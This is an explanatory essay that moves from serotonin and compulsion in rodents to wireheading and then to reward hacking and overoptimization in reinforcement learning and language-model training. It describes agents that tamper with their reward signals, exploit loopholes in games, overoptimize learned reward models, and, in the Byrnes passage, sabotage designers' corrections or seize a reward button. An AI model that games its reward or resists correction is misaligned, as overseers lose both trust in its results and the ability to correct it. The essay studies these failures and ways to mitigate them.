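*Reduced forebrain serotonin transmission is causally involved in the development of compulsive cocaine seeking in rats* (Pelloux, Dilleen and colleagues, 2012) had reached a similar conclusion about serotonin nine years earlier. The researchers let rats take increasing amounts of cocaine, then sometimes punished them for seeking it. About 20 percent kept seeking it despite the punishment, and these rats had markedly lower serotonin activity in the forebrain. Heavy cocaine use could have caused the lower activity, but when the researchers depleted serotonin in rats that had taken cocaine only for a short time, those rats became compulsive too.

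Here, raising serotonin also reduced compulsion that already existed, which seems to conflict with the Geneva mouse results. But the experiments differ in several ways. The rats were seeking cocaine, while the mice were stimulating their dopamine neurons. Everitt, one of the rat researchers, explains in the review *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* (2014) that their method separates the actions that lead to a drug from the action that delivers it. An animal might give up the earlier actions more easily than the final one.

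The receptors differed as well. In the rats, a drug that activates 2C receptors reversed the effect of serotonin depletion, and one that blocks them made normal rats compulsive. Cardozo Pinto and colleagues later found that the same receptors limit cocaine's appeal to mice. Li and colleagues suggest that 2C receptors may change a drug's immediate effects, whereas the 1B receptors in their pathway affect only whether use becomes compulsive.

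*The role of the serotonin transporter in prefrontal cortex glutamatergic signaling* describes rats with no serotonin transporter, which took more cocaine than normal rats in both short and long sessions. *Hypersensitivity to amphetamine's psychomotor and reinforcing effects in serotonin transporter knockout rats* (Caffino, Verheij and colleagues, 2020) reports that such rats are also more sensitive to amphetamine. Without a transporter to clear it away, serotonin should stay high throughout these rats' lives, so it should protect them if more serotonin is always better. But cocaine cannot raise their serotonin by blocking the transporter, and in that respect they resemble the vulnerable Geneva mice. The rats were also more anxious, which the researchers think drove some of their cocaine use. In these studies, "compulsive" intake means intake during long sessions, not intake despite punishment.

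The result that fits worst with the idea that serotonin restrains drug taking comes from a study of heroin. In *Role of serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus in heroin self-administration*, Li, McCloskey and colleagues (2024) trained male rats to press a lever for heroin and then paired some of the infusions with shocks. Of 27 rats, 10 carried on and 17 cut back sharply. Some of the rats had an artificial receptor that let another drug switch on the serotonin neurons of the dorsal raphe. Switching on these neurons made the rats that resisted punishment take more heroin, both with and without shocks, but did not change how much the other rats took. Switching the neurons off in a separate group made no difference.

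The researchers could not fully explain this. Rats take more infusions when each contains less heroin, so serotonin might have made the drug less satisfying. But when there were no shocks, a weaker dose made all the rats take more, whereas serotonin affected only some of them. Serotonin might instead have made the shocks less unpleasant, but then it should have helped the punishment-sensitive rats keep taking heroin, and it should have had no effect when there were no shocks.

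I don't think the heroin result refutes the Geneva mechanism. The study compared six resistant rats with six sensitive ones, and the drug activated serotonin neurons that reach many parts of the brain, not just one set of fibers. The rats had also been taking heroin for weeks, so it may have been too late to prevent the habit from forming. The result does count against the simpler claim that serotonin protects against compulsion in general.

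The University of Geneva estimates that about 20 percent of people who use cocaine become addicted, compared with 30 percent for opiates. We would expect this difference if the serotonin that cocaine raises protects against addiction, but the drugs differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence. Trials of drugs that raise serotonin have had mixed results. *Substance Addiction Rehabilitation Drugs* describes a double-blind trial that found some evidence that people taking citalopram abstained from cocaine for longer and had more clean urine tests than people taking a placebo. Li, Simmler and colleagues cite pilot trials with diverging results, and McNally and colleagues consider the case for treating addiction this way unclear. One reason for the mixed results might be that serotonin mainly prevents compulsion from developing, while people usually enter such trials after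 they have lost control of their drug use.

Lowering serotonin has a somewhat clearer effect on people who are not addicted. *The neurochemical substrates of habitual and goal-directed control* summarizes research in which healthy volunteers with depleted serotonin relied more on habit. They became worse at adjusting their actions to get rewards, but better at adjusting them to avoid losses. The improvement in avoiding losses is hard to reconcile with the idea that low serotonin makes people ignore bad consequences.

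McNally and colleagues distinguish three reasons why animals and people may persist in an action despite punishment: they fail to recognize that it causes harm, they place too much value on what it brings, or they cannot change their behavior. In one experiment they describe, young adults chose between two actions, only one of which sometimes brought a penalty. Those who kept choosing that action wanted to avoid the penalty as much as anyone else, but had formed wrong beliefs about its cause. Some changed their behavior once they were told the true cause. A chemical that made penalties weigh more heavily would not help someone who blamed the wrong action for them.

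### Complicated signals as a defense against parasites

Animals may have evolved defenses against parasites that manipulate their brains, although they had no reason to evolve any against electrodes. Many parasites change how their hosts behave. Some worms make gammarids, small shrimp-like crustaceans, swim toward light and cling near the surface, where birds eat them and become infected. In *Invisible Designers*, Del Giudice (2019) argues that hundreds of millions of years of such attacks have shaped the brain's signaling, and that some of its apparently needless complexity may be a defense.

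His comparison between gammarids and rats illustrates the idea. Injecting a gammarid with serotonin alone reproduces all the worms' effects on its behavior. Rats infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma* lose their fear of the smell of cats and may even become attracted to it. The parasite increases dopamine production, but giving rats more dopamine does not have the same effect, and if anything makes them more cautious. *Toxoplasma* seems to need other changes too, perhaps in the hormones testosterone and vasopressin.

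Suppose a parasite has to set three chemicals to the right levels to produce some behavior, and each has four possible levels. There are 4³ = 64 combinations to try, and with six chemicals there are 4,096. Del Giudice cites evolutionary models in which the time a parasite needs to break its host's chemical code grows steeply, sometimes exponentially, as the code becomes more complex. Timing can make the task even harder, because the brain releases many hormones in pulses, and a constant supply of the same hormone may do nothing or have the opposite effect.

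Redundancy is a separate defense, because an attacker achieves little by disabling one chemical if several can each keep a behavior going. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working*, a popular summary of the argument, adds that a signal might sometimes have the opposite of the expected effect, just to confuse an attacker.

Del Giudice acknowledges that this is speculative. Complicated signals have other uses, such as allowing finer control, and nobody has shown that parasites caused any particular feature of the mammalian brain. Rats also differ from gammarids in size, body temperature and much else. Extra components also give a system more ways to fail. Separate pathways often have to pass through a few shared hubs so that the brain can coordinate them, and parasites tend to attack these hubs. His examples include dopamine and serotonin.

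Cocaine makes it difficult to extend the argument to wireheading. It acts on three neuromodulators at once, so having several neuromodulators does not by itself force an attacker to solve a separate problem for each. Because cocaine blocks the clearing of chemicals that the brain has released, it can also amplify the brain's signals without reproducing their pattern of pulses. Del Giudice himself notes that the immediate effects of cocaine and heroin are intense, although they wear off within hours.

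I think the main problem is that parasites and electrodes have different tasks. *Toxoplasma* has to produce a specific behavior, approaching cats, and a complicated code makes that hard. An electrode only has to make the rat repeat whatever it just did. The rat's own learning then connects the pulse to the lever, and the lever to the way through a maze.

The same difference weakens another proposed defense. Del Giudice suggests that individual animals may use slightly different versions of the same chemical code, so that a parasite adapted to one host is poorly adapted to the next. Many parasites get only one test per host, when a predator either eats the host or does not. A rat pressing a lever to stimulate its own brain can make thousands of attempts an hour, all on the same brain. A more complicated code therefore offers little protection when the learner stimulates its own reward.

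The Geneva experiments nevertheless suggest that several signals can help if they have opposing effects. Del Giudice reports that parasites often succeed by attacking several mechanisms at once, but cocaine's effect on serotonin made compulsion less likely, partly counteracting its effect on dopamine. Li, Simmler and colleagues note that the balance between a drug's effects on the dopamine and serotonin transporters may predict how addictive it is. Opposing signals therefore protect against crude interference that moves both together, but not against a drug that acts on dopamine alone.

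### Why a planning agent may not want its reward signal

Animals that can plan might be protected in a different way, by not wanting the stimulation in the first place. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes sets out the reasoning for an agent that learns a model of the world, imagines what different plans would lead to, and chooses the plan that looks best.

Such an agent cannot use its reward function to find out how much reward an untried plan would bring, so it relies on estimates learned from past rewards. Byrnes calls these estimates desires, and a separate learning process uses prediction errors to adjust them. The agent as a whole is therefore built to maximize reward, but its planner pursues friendship, candy or whatever else has acquired value. The planner pursues the reward signal itself only if the idea of that signal has acquired value too.

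Byrnes gives two main reasons why a learner might not come to want its own reward signal. First, if learning gives credit to whatever comes just before a surprising reward, the signal arrives too late to get much credit. Second, the earliest good explanation of a reward tends to persist. A child learns early that candy predicts a certain reward. When the child later learns that certain brain signals accompany that pleasure, the reward is already expected, so no prediction error is left to make the child want those signals.

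Byrnes thinks this is why almost everyone has at most a weak drive toward wireheading. All else being equal, people would like to feel better, but they also care about other things. Someone who hears that an electrode would feel wonderful can weigh that against work and family and decline. His explanation does not conflict with Africa and Ting's proof, because the proof is about the best possible policy and Byrnes is describing what an agent comes to want as it learns.

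The protection is fragile, though, because it depends on the agent not having tried the stimulation. Suppose food is worth 5 to a rat, and a pulse of current from a lever counts as a reward of 10. The rat expects nothing from the lever, so its first press produces a prediction error of 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the lever's value rises to 1. After seven presses it is about 5.2, and the rat prefers the lever to food. The rat never needs to know what a reward signal is. Olds's first rat went back to a place, presumably because it had noticed that place when the current came on.

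The same would apply to a person who tried an electrode out of curiosity. The unexpected reward would change the desires that had made them cautious. Even a weak drive could lead someone to try one if they could do so without giving up anything they cared about. Byrnes's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that merely knowing about electrodes won't make people seek them out, but much less reason to expect that people could use one and remain indifferent.

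A planner can anticipate that direct stimulation of reward would change what it wants, and avoid it. Byrnes would not mind if his taste in ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry, but he would object strongly to anything that would make him stop loving his children. Someone who expects an electrode to have that effect has a good reason to refuse it, and that reason comes from what they already want rather than from a second neuromodulator.

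This motive would be a problem in an artificial agent, however, because an agent that protected its desires from a lever would also have reason to protect them from designers who wanted to correct its mistakes. Byrnes expects such an agent to sabotage the process that edits its desires unless it comes to value being corrected. He still thinks controlling a robot with a literal reward button would be a bad idea, because the robot might want to take the button for itself.

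## When do several rewards behave differently from one?

A robot with a reward button has only one signal to take control of. Its designers could give it more reward signals, but theorists disagree about whether that would make a real difference.

### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021) proposes that maximizing one reward could be enough to produce intelligence. A squirrel that acts only to avoid hunger still has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals. Maximizing one reward in a rich enough world would therefore push an agent to develop perception, memory and social skills. The choice of reward may not matter much, since an agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, quarrying stone or building a company that collects pebbles. Silver and colleagues accept that agents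 can have several objectives, but they say one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They treat learning from several rewards as a special case.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that the pebble collector closely resembles the paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical superintelligent machine that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They want agents to learn from a vector reward, a list of numbers that stay separate, instead of a scalar reward, a single number. They regard a scalar as a special case of a vector, a list with one entry.

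Vamplew and colleagues base their safety argument on the premise that designers will probably get the reward wrong at first. If a self-driving car has learned separately how its actions affect travel time, energy use and the risk of injury, it can adapt almost at once when people change the balance between them, whereas a car that has learned only from the total has to learn again. Separate signals also let an overseer see which objective the agent sacrificed, and let the agent hand a decision back to people when it faces an unfamiliar trade-off, such as one caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a superhuman agent might deceive its overseers anyway. Most of these benefits come from people being able to inspect and reweight the signals, so a designer could get them even if the agent maximized the sum.

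The biological part of their case is weaker. They point out that no known chemical or brain region acts as a universal reward, and that the brain values food more when an animal is hungry and water more when it is thirsty. But a single reward can do that too:

reward = hunger × food eaten + thirst × water drunk

If hunger and thirst count as part of the animal's situation, weighing its drives by context is one fixed rule that gives one number. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also think a single reward is insufficient, but they acknowledge that having many drives, or weighing them by context, doesn't prove it. They also cite the differences among dopamine neurons, but on Daw and Engelhard's account those neurons share one reward.

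Byrnes gives a better biological example in *Reward Is Not Enough*. When a young bird is learning its song, the part of its brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song sounds better. But the bird also has to choose between practicing and looking for food, and practice is most worthwhile when the song is still bad. Suppose song quality runs from 0 to 1, the reward for singing well equals the quality, and the reward for choosing to practice equals 1 minus the quality. The two always add up to 1, so a bird that received only the sum could not learn to sing from it. Byrnes cites research indicating that birds send different signals to different parts of the brain, which avoids this problem.

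Separate training may also prevent a kind of wireheading. Suppose a camper sees a spider and his whole brain changes to make that experience less likely. He would learn to avoid the campsite, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or stop recognizing spiders. Byrnes thinks real brains avoid this because they train basic perception to predict accurately, not to maximize reward, and because the circuits that calculate reward hardly learn at all. He would similarly train an AI system's communication for honesty, separately from its planning, though he warns that parts with different rewards might try to trick each other.

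Silver and Sutton have since suggested drawing rewards from many measurements of the world, which Byrnes criticizes in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A designer with many measurements still has to choose how to combine them. Unless each measurement is used to train a different part of the agent, that choice determines whether the agent behaves as if it had more than one reward.

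### Rules for each step and rules for totals

Several rewards combined in a fixed weighted sum act as a single reward. The 2002 version of opponency is an example, because an animal that subtracts punishments from rewards still learns from one number.

A more complicated formula for combining rewards still produces a single reward if the agent applies it separately at every step. For example, taking the lower of two signals at each step is a fixed rule that turns what happened into one number, and any such rule is a reward function.

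Taking the lower of two reward signals at each step can give a different result from taking the lower of their totals. Suppose an animal eats one unit of food in the morning and drinks one unit of water in the evening. The lower signal is 0 both times, so the first rule gives 0 for the day. The food and water signals each total 1, so the second rule gives 1.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this limitation is general. They consider rules that rank an agent's policies, its complete ways of behaving, by the expected total of each reward. By a single reward they mean one that depends only on the present situation and action. They show that if any single reward produces the same ranking as the rule, then some weighted sum does too. Apart from trivial cases, none of these rules qualifies:

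- ranking policies by their lowest total
- ranking them by the most important reward and using the others only to break ties
- counting how many totals reach a threshold
- maximizing one total once another has reached a threshold

Whether an animal should look for food or water depends on how much of each it has already had, and a reward that ignores the past cannot reflect that.

Memory solves part of the problem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe a reward that pays for the improvement each step makes to the history so far:

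reward = score of the history with this step − score of the history before it

If the score is the lower of the two totals, the animal gets 0 for the morning's food and 1 for the evening's water, which is the right answer for the day. In general, such a reward may require the agent to remember its entire history, but here it needs only two running totals, much as an agent with homeostatic rewards keeps track of its needs.

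A similar problem arises with only one signal. An ordinary agent prefers a 50% chance of 11 units, worth 5.5 on average, to a guaranteed 5. A designer might want a more cautious agent that values each additional unit less than the last. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no reward that ignores history can reproduce the standard formulas for this kind of caution in every environment.

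Even with memory, a limit on an average can't be turned into an ordinary single reward. Suppose a day of foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 2 percent chance of death, while a day in its burrow brings neither. If the animal can accept an average risk of 1 percent a day, it should forage on half its days. If the limit is replaced with a penalty for each percentage point of risk, the animal should forage every day when the penalty is below 5 units of food and never when it is above 5. At exactly 5, every mixture is equally good. Hamidi and Deacon think many biological drives work like limits, because temperature, acidity and other bodily variables have lethal limits. They see such drives as conditions to satisfy instead of quantities to maximize.

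An agent can still learn such a goal from one number at a time if the rule behind the number changes. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) treats learning as a game in which one player chooses the agent's behavior and the other sets the costs. In the foraging example, the second player would raise the penalty for risk when the animal took too much and lower it when the animal could accept more. With a suitable goal, the agent's behavior, averaged over training, approaches the best solution. The agent maximizes a single number throughout, as Silver and colleagues propose, but no fixed reward function could replace the changing one. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022) uses the same approach to train agents to behave in diverse ways.

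These limits depend on what counts as expressing a goal. A single reward is always enough if the goal is one particular way of behaving, with no randomness or memory. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows this by assigning a reward of +1 to the desired action in each situation and −1 to any other. But to write that reward, a designer would already have to know what the agent should do in every situation. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including imperfect ones, because real agents rarely find the best policy.

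Bowling and colleagues list five conditions that preferences must meet before a single reward can represent them. One is that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this excludes goals with no common scale, such as justice and mercy, in some people's view. Separate signals could record both without ranking them, but the agent still has to act, and any rule it uses to choose will rank them in practice unless it passes the decision to a person. Vector rewards cannot express every task either, according to a proof by Miura cited in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

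### A boat with two signals

A hypothetical version of the boat-racing game CoastRunners shows how these rules affect reward hacking. Suppose the agent receives one reward signal for points and another for progress along the course. Racing as intended earns 6 points and 6 units of progress. Circling in the lagoon earns 20 points but only 1 unit of progress. Tampering with the game's memory sets both signals to 20.

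| Rule for the race's totals | Honest racing (6, 6) | Circling (20, 1) | Tampering (20, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 12 | 21 | 40 |
| Take the lower one | 6 | 1 | 20 |
| Cap each at 8, then add | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| Count points only if progress reaches 5 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

Adding the totals ranks circling above racing as intended. The other rules rank racing higher because they limit how far extra points can make up for missing progress.

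A different weighting would also work against circling, but not against every exploit. If progress counts three times as much as points, honest racing scores 24 and circling scores 23. Now suppose the boat can also earn 1 point and 20 units of progress by shuttling back and forth across a checkpoint, which scores 61 under the same weights. For honest racing to beat circling, progress has to count more than 2.8 times as much as points. For honest racing to beat shuttling, progress has to count less than about 0.36 times as much. No weighting meets both conditions, but taking the lower total or capping each total ranks both exploits below honest racing. Vamplew and colleagues make the general objection that, with weighted sums, some good compromises never score highest under any weights.

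But applying the rule to totals creates another loophole. A boat that spent half the race circling and half shuttling would collect 10.5 of each signal. Its lower total would be 10.5, compared with 6 for racing properly, and its capped score would be 16, compared with 12. The boat would score higher without racing properly because each behavior would make up for the other's shortfall in one of the signals.

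This loophole is closely related to the formal results. Independence, another of the conditions that Bowling and colleagues list, requires that someone who prefers an apple to a banana still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either one with chocolate. Ranking policies by the lower of their two average totals violates this condition. That rule ranks honest racing above circling. But if a coin toss decides whether the boat shuttles instead, the average totals become 3.5 and 13 for honest racing and 10.5 and 10.5 for circling, so the rule ranks circling higher.

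Taking the lower signal at every step closes the loophole. If the signals arrive at a steady rate, spending half the race circling and half shuttling earns 1 in total, while racing as intended earns 6. By the earlier definition, this is still a single reward. The protection comes from having a second measurement and using it well, which doesn't require giving the agent a vector reward. However, a boat that raced as intended but collected all its points on one stretch and made all its progress on another would earn nothing.

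None of the rules in the table stops the boat from tampering with both signals. Tampering produces more of each signal than honest racing does, so any rule that treats more of both as better will favor tampering. Lowering the cap to 6 would make the two tie at 12, leaving the boat no reason to prefer either. To set that cap, the designer would also need to know in advance how much honest racing earns.

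Several signals, then, protect against gaming only if the combining rule limits what the agent can gain from any one of them and the signals don't fail together. Suppose the boat can rewrite its points but not its progress. If it races as intended and also sets its points to 20, the lower of its two totals is still 6, so it gains nothing by tampering. Training a language model with several reward models protects less against gaming if those models share mistakes.

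### Goals left out of the reward

Reward signals can be accurate and still omit something the designer cares about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of the designer's goals. In their example, a recommendation system's designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the reward counts only the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100, so once the sum reaches 100, improving one means reducing another.

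Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below 0:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Reward | Designer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designer benefits at first because revenue and engagement were being neglected. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising while the designer's outcomes get worse, which is called overoptimization.

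Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent of this kind settles into a final state, every omitted goal falls to its lowest possible level. They also show when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, this happens when pushing the world too far in any direction is impossible or bad, and at least one omitted goal can fall far enough. Under those conditions, no incomplete set of signals is safe to optimize indefinitely. Adding diversity to the reward in the example raises the designer's final total to 17.3, but well-being still ends at 0.

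The combining rules that helped with the boat help less here. Taking the lower of revenue and engagement leads to the same final state, because the two rise together. A cap can help, because the proof assumes that more of a rewarded quantity is always better. If revenue and engagement added no reward above 5, the system would have no reason to take more from diversity or well-being once both reached 5, but it would have no reason to preserve them either. A cap of 8 would have no effect, because neither revenue nor engagement reaches 8.

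One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is for the agent to leave every omitted goal as it found it. Gains in a suitably designed reward are then real gains for the designer, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the omitted goals. A related idea is to require that the agent can always return to its starting state, but Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses this requirement across all environments.

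The designer can also keep revising the reward. At the start of the example, it makes sense to reward revenue and engagement, because a small increase in either uses much less of the shared limit than a small increase in diversity or well-being. Once all four reach 5, the designer should stop the system. This works in the model if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond and does not interfere with the revisions. Separate signals could help the designer notice when the balance has changed, if one of them measures what is being lost.

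### Rewards that misrank behavior

Even a reward that includes everything the designer cares about can give its parts the wrong weights. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward hackable if it ranks any policy above one that the designer actually prefers. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

Suppose the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. A reward of 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it is higher for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Adding a reward of 1 for the bedroom makes it unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. The total reward is then sometimes the same for outcomes the owner values differently, but it is never higher for the outcome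 the owner values less.

This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns an average reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen earns nothing but is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the designer would or treats them all as equal. The only exception is when the designer has no preferences among policies. The result still holds when only policies that already score well are considered.

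A weighted sum of several signals is a single reward, so the theorem applies to it no matter how many signals it combines. The theorem does not apply directly to rules such as taking the lower total, but those rules can also misrank policies, as the example of the boat that tampers with both signals shows.

In practice, a hackable reward may never lead to hacking, especially if the designer limits how hard the agent optimizes it. Skalse and colleagues say their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, since it counts reversals that an agent would be very unlikely to find. One such reversal is a robot that solves climate change without washing any dishes, and so scores badly on a dishwashing reward. Skalse and colleagues also show that if the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from, some useful unhackable reward always exists.

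*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, based on a reference policy such as typical human driving. A proxy reward is good if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, circling in the lagoon is hacking if the boat races worse than an ordinary one.

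The definition also shows why agreement between signals can mislead. Points and progress might both track good racing closely in every ordinary race, but a designer who saw only those races would not learn that the boat could rewrite both. To find out whether the signals fail together, the designer has to train an agent to increase them and measure the result without using either one.

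## Have several reward signals reduced overoptimization in language models?

Researchers have trained language models with ensembles of similar reward models, with rewards for different goals, and with a penalty based on the model's internal activity. Some also tested whether the signals failed together.

### Training against a learned reward

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The reward is usually 0 until the answer is finished, when the model receives one score for the whole answer. The discount factor is usually 1.

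The score often comes from a reward model, a second language model trained on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Its training assumes that

chance that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that A will be chosen about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded choices. The reward model learns only from the collected answers, so its scores become less reliable as the language model learns to write different ones.

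Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning are two common ways to optimize against a reward model. Best-of-n sampling, the method from the earlier toy example, keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far either method has moved from the original model. It is the average of ln(new probability ÷ original probability) over the new answers. For best-of-n sampling it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among four answers gives 0.64 and choosing among a thousand gives 5.9.

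### How overoptimization grows

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgments, which are expensive. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the small reward models. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

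If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

A score of 0 is the original model's average, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers. It falls back to 0 when d is 4, which would take about 24 million answers. In the second formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

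Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but a larger language model did not overoptimize more. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

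Simple random errors cannot explain the fall. If quality and errors both follow a normal distribution and are independent, then

expected rise in quality = rise in reward × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of errors)

If quality and the reward's error have equal variances, half of any increase in reward is real, so the reward overstates the improvement but quality never declines. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from errors that follow a different pattern.

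Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits their results too, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each reward model could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6.

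For the smallest reward models, the plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but straight-line growth fitted badly. The theory behind the result also suggests that the KL divergence allowed during optimization should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons from the same judge justify only about 2.3 more units.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Suppose the penalty is half the variance of the scores:

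| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Overrated by one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | −0.68 |

The mean favors the overrated answer because one large mistake outweighs four correct scores. The other two rules favor the good answer.

The experiments followed Gao's design with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some of them, the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels, since people often disagree about which answer is better. With these noisy labels, best-of-n sampling still overoptimized when it chose answers by the ensemble's mean reward, but not when it used either of the more cautious rules, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. Ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single reward model by up to about 75 percent with noisy labels and up to about 30 percent with clean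 ones.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimization but stopped it only when combined with a small KL divergence penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five reward models rose about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean score, and about 20 percent when it trained with the disagreement penalty. So without the disagreement penalty, the language model was moving toward answers that only some of the reward models overrated.

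*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a version that needs less compute, in which one reward model has three output layers that each give a score. This also reduced overoptimization compared with a single score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after testing ensembles on real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 per task and model size. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about answers optimized against one of them, especially if the reward models came from different language models.

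This design varied independence without changing the number of models. In one test, the system chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared its choice with a summary from the unoptimized model. Greater independence more than doubled the improvement from using five reward models instead of one. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with five that shared an original model, and 90 percent with five from different original models.

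Even the more independent ensembles shared some mistakes. About 8 percent of answers in the human comparisons for the helpfulness task were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and led to longer passages being copied from the source. Training for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances of error. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a penalty for disagreement would not have prevented them.

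The larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, detected less overoptimization than a separate language model that was not. The ensembles still scored higher than single reward models with both evaluators.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar point, that a growing ensemble cancels its members' independent errors but still leads the language model toward any bias they share. For an average of k scores with equally large errors, the standard formula is

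error variance of the average = error variance of one × (correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ k)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 60 percent of a single model's, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 50.5 percent. With a correlation of 0.2, averaging five reduces it to 36 percent. In line with this, Coste and colleagues found that adding a fourth reward model improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

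### Stopping a signal before it does harm

A useful reward signal can become misleading past a certain point. Rewarding length, for instance, might help a model that writes one-line summaries but harm one that already writes too much. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed finding the point where each component of the reward stops helping, and training the model to reach that point but not exceed it.

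*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method from several rule-based rewards to one learned reward model. First, the researchers train language models to maximize the reward without restraint, and plot the gold score to see where it peaks. They then train a new model to stay as close as possible to the original while reaching the reward found at that peak. The weight on the reward changes during training:

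new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current reward)

Suppose the target is 0.6, the step size is 0.5 and the weight is 1. A current reward of 0.4 raises the weight to 1.1, while a reward of 0.8 lowers it to 0.9. This adjustment works like the changing penalty for risk in the foraging example, and it limits how much one component can contribute.

The target comes from the gold score. This is a sensible way to use occasional measurements of true quality, but developers who cannot measure it at all have no way to set the target. The target may also be wrong for a different kind of behavior, since a model could reach the same reward by exploiting a flaw that the first run never found. With several components, the best stopping point for one may depend on the levels of the others.

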